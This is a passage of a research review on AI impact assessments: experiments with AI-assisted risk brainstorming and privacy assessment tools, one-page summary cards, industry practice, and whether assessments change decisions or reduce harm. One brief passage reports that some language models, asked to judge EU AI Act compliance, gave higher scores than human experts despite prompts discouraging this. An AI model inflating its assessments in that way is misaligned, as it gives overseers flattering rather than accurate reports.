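Some teams started from a blank canvas, while others used one of two structured methods. In the Futures Wheel, a team imagines that the product has become common, writes down what would happen next, and then asks what would follow from each answer. In Empathy Mapping, a team picks a person the product affects and writes down what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel.

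Some teams also had the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It could give hints, refine and group ideas, and find real incidents involving similar products.

The researchers recruited a pool of 90 online raters who used AI regularly and worked in law or AI engineering. Five of them scored each idea.

| | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidneys, no AI | Kidneys, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
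| Benefits, risks and mitigations listed | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| How specific risks were to the product (1–3) | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
| Novelty of risks (1–3) | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 3.85 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI listed 48% more ideas. The raters found these ideas more plausible, more probable, larger in effect and easier to engage with, but hardly more original. For the kidney system, the counts add up to 41% more ideas with AI, but the paper's text gives 22%, which matches the increase in benefits alone. The only clear gains in quality there were risks that were more specific to the product and mitigations that were slightly more effective.

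The structured methods worked clearly better than the blank canvas for the chatbot, so the researchers dropped the blank canvas when they moved on to the kidney system.

Teams found the AI most useful when they had run out of ideas or were running out of time. An early version offered ideas unprompted every five to seven minutes, which one participant called "patronising". The final version responded only when asked, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. Participants particularly liked having it sort their notes into groups. But one participant said team members became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure, which is worrying because that was one of the main times they used it.

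The AI mostly suggested risks related to the model's capabilities, while people identified more of the long-term and systemic risks. The benefits agency's fraud model is a specialised system, like the kidney one, and its worst effect comes from a payment rule. An AI assistant might quickly list biased data and false flags but leave the team to identify missed rent payments. GPT-4.1 is old by now, and a newer model would probably give better-informed answers about both kidneys and benefits, but someone would still have to supply the fact that payments stop for six weeks.

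Using the AI also made participants more confident about assessing risk (3.80 against 3.03 on five-point scales), less anxious (1.77 against 2.47) and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to friends or family (2.74 against 1.97). The researchers count this as an improvement, and it may be one, but feeling better about the product doesn't clearly show that an exercise meant to find dangers has succeeded.

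The experiment had ten workshops for ten combinations of product, method and AI, so each combination seems to have had one team. A single talkative or knowledgeable team could therefore account for some of the differences. The raters also judged short descriptions of imaginary products, so they could assess whether a risk sounded plausible but not whether it would happen.

### The questions on the form

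The wording of a form also affects which risks people notice. Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari's *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* describes an 80-minute class in March 2023 in which 38 students worked in small teams. Each team filled in Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's template or a form from the US government's CIO Council for an imaginary video chatbot, intended either for general use or for screening job applicants. The students played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users.

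Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. Their new concerns often came from the form they had used. Five students who had used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards, and nobody who had used another form did. Several who had used the CIO Council's form, the only one of the three with a question about under-18s, worried about children.

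Before the exercise, nobody had listed effects on people who would never use the product, such as workers who might lose their jobs to it. Afterwards several students did, and more students than before suggested ways to reduce a harm instead of only naming it.

Johnson and Heidari call this preliminary evidence. They ran no significance tests, and the students knew nothing about how a real company would use the form. No group discussed the product without a form, so the discussion alone might have changed some minds. Discussion is a less likely explanation for the stereotyping result, because the other teams had discussions too. If the benefits agency's form asked how long somebody might go without income, its assessor would be much more likely to write about the payment stop.

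### Privacy assessments written with an AI tool

In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of helping people without privacy expertise write a privacy impact assessment. They recruited 24 people who design or develop AI products. Twelve used a tool that used GPT-4.1 to suggest uses, risks and questions about mitigation, and the other twelve used a Google Docs template with the same steps. Each person assessed an invented product, either an assistant that summarises meetings or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post. They had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to plan mitigations.

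Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which came from the AI tool. On their six-point scale, 3 meant "slightly disagree" and 4 meant "slightly agree".

| Experts' average rating | Template | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan addresses the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The plan is specific to the product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
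| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

The AI group did better on every measure, and both groups were better at finding risks than at dealing with them. The writers didn't seem to notice either difference. They were more optimistic than the experts, expecting their plans to be effective for 56 of the 72 risks, and the two groups gave their tools almost identical usability scores.

It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the writers. Some of them copied the AI's text into their assessments unchanged, and the experiment included no assessments written by the AI alone. The experts also found the AI group's risks much clearer, and clear writing may have raised the other scores. Everyone had either the tool or the template, so the experiment didn't test whether the template was better than a blank page.

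This was also a privacy review, organised around twelve types of privacy risk, such as surveillance and exposure, so the results may not carry over to other harms, such as unpaid rent.

### AI that checks the paperwork

Before building their own assistant, the brainstorming researchers found eight studies of AI tools for impact assessment. All the tools helped individuals rather than teams. Some generated lists of risks, and one prefilled parts of the report.

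An organisation that drafts its assessments with AI will be tempted to review them with AI too. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested a similar use of AI by having ten language models judge whether technical documents complied with the EU AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the median human expert's in 113 of 120 cases. Some models gave higher scores than the experts did, despite prompts meant to discourage this.

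A model like this could help spot an empty section or a missing appeal process, but it would be less useful if the document left out the important fact. If the benefits agency's draft doesn't mention that payments stop, neither a person nor a model reading only the draft can object to that. A person at the agency could ask the payments office.

### A one-page summary

A thorough assessment may have little effect if nobody reads it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page summary of a system's benefits, risks, mitigations and data, with contact details for reporting a problem. They compared it with a full report in an online experiment involving 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public.

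Each participant read the card for one system and the report for another. One system recognised supermarket customers at the checkout by their faces, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, the participant wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the paper's authors marked the emails out of five without knowing which document the writer had read.

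| | Mark with report | Mark with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

People wrote better emails in less time with the card, and most of them preferred it, though some found it too simple for a complicated decision. The marking scheme probably favoured the card somewhat, because it rewarded emails for covering risks, mitigations, benefits and data, which the card sets out under separate headings. The marks also measured how well people argued, not whether they reached the right conclusion.

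One of the example cards in the paper is for an assistant that allocates housing benefit, so the format would suit the benefits agency. The design limits each entry to about eleven words, which is enough to say that 4,000 honest people wait six weeks for payment. A vague entry would also fit, so although a card can make a frank assessment much easier to use, it can't correct an evasive one.

This experiment comes closer to a real decision than the others because the emails were addressed to an ethics committee or to the organisation using the system. However, the committee did not exist, and nobody had a product to launch.

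### Time, incentives, expertise and authority

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do responsible AI work in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns, so the review covers much more than impact assessments. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Another is Andrew Selbst, who in 2021 doubted that compulsory assessments would soon make companies consider social harms early.

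Conditions have improved. In the earlier studies, a few motivated employees typically improvised the work. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, standard procedures and routine testing.

Practitioners are still short of time. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put other AI development ahead of responsible AI. Practitioners often have to work to the product team's schedule and budget, which can leave them time for only a superficial check. Startups have even less time to spare.

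Incentives often discourage the work too. Practitioners described pushback from managers when their work would cost money or delay a launch, and some said that colleagues avoided the field because other projects got more resources. Legal requirements helped because practitioners could present the work as necessary for selling the product. Requests from customers also helped. A few studies found companies that counted documentation towards employees' performance targets, which should at least encourage employees to write it.

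Lack of expertise was as common a complaint as lack of priority. Some developers mistakenly tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. Others ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. An assessment based on either kind of work could still look professional.

Lack of authority may be the hardest of these problems for employees to fix. One participant in the Privy study said that an employee can raise a privacy risk, but leaders decide whether to do anything about it. Another doubted that developers' reports would reach the leaders, because a developer wouldn't want to get into trouble for having missed something. At the benefits agency, the assessor could write an excellent page about the payment stop, but the head of a programme meant to catch fraud would receive it and might not act on it.

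Most of this evidence comes from practitioners describing their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, only two included controlled experiments, and only nine had participants from Asia. The review excluded studies limited to the public sector. The evidence includes convincing reasons why a good assessment might be ignored, but no estimate of how often this happens.

### Do assessments change decisions?

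High ratings for an assessment's text are weak evidence that the assessment will change anything. Suppose two people assess the fraud model. One lists 30 plausible risks, each with a sensible mitigation, and mentions the payment stop at number 22. The other writes half a page saying that four in five flags are wrong and that the agency should keep paying people until an investigator has read the file. The first assessment would probably score better in most of these experiments, but the second might spare most of the 4,000 honest claimants a payment stop, if the official in charge agreed.

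The most direct evidence on whether assessments affect decisions comes from research projects. *ESR* (2021) evaluated an "Ethics and Society Review" of AI research, in which researchers had to consider the wider effects of their projects. In 58% of survey responses, researchers said the process had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among researchers who had gone back and forth with the reviewers.

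The interview results were less impressive. Four researchers named a specific change they had made, including one who had changed the project's main research question. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work, while five thought it had changed nothing. These are the researchers' own accounts, and people who like a process may overstate its effects. It's also much easier to change a research plan than a product that customers are waiting for.

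Academic conferences have also reviewed the ethics of AI papers. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), earlier studies of such reviews didn't examine whether the reviews shape the research. The paper looks at what happens to flagged papers when their authors resubmit them. A similar study of impact assessments could compare a team's plan before the review with the system it launched.

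There is less evidence about systems in use. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers prepared interview questions about a completed fundamental rights assessment of a municipal system called Avola. One question was why the municipality had deployed the system without "proper tools" for evaluating and auditing it. People evidently knew about this serious gap and went ahead anyway. The assessment may still have led to other improvements, and one system can't show what usually happens.

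The US Department of Veterans Affairs moved four AI uses out of deployment around the federal deadline, but the public doesn't know whether an assessment was the reason. Organisations could make the effects of assessments much easier to study by recording what they changed after each one and why. Recording that an assessment led to no changes would be just as useful to researchers, though managers might be less willing to do it.

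### Do fewer people get hurt?

No published study seems to compare the harm predicted in an AI impact assessment with the harm that followed, or to measure whether assessments reduce harm. None of the experiments above could do either, because they used imaginary products.

Comparing assessed systems with unassessed ones wouldn't show whether assessments reduce harm. Organisations are supposed to assess their riskiest systems, so the assessed ones could easily cause more harm even if every assessment helped. The most successful assessments might also be missing from the data, because a system that an agency abandons after assessing it has no record of harm.

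A government could avoid some of this by phasing in the requirement. If 40 benefits agencies were planning fraud models, it could choose 20 at random to complete an assessment this year and have the other 20 do so next year. It could count wrongly stopped payments, missed rent and successful appeals in both groups. Any agency that dropped its model would have to stay in the count. The government would also have to accept 20 agencies going ahead without an assessment for a year, though many agencies have done that already.

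Checking a prediction is easier, and one agency can do it alone. Before launch, the benefits agency's assessor could write down how many honest claimants the model would flag and how many of them would miss a rent payment. After three months, the model would have flagged about 1,000 honest claimants. The agency could ask a random sample of them whether they had missed rent and compare the answers with the forecast. The agency would learn how well its assessor understood the people whose payments would stop, though this wouldn't prove that the assessment had protected anyone.
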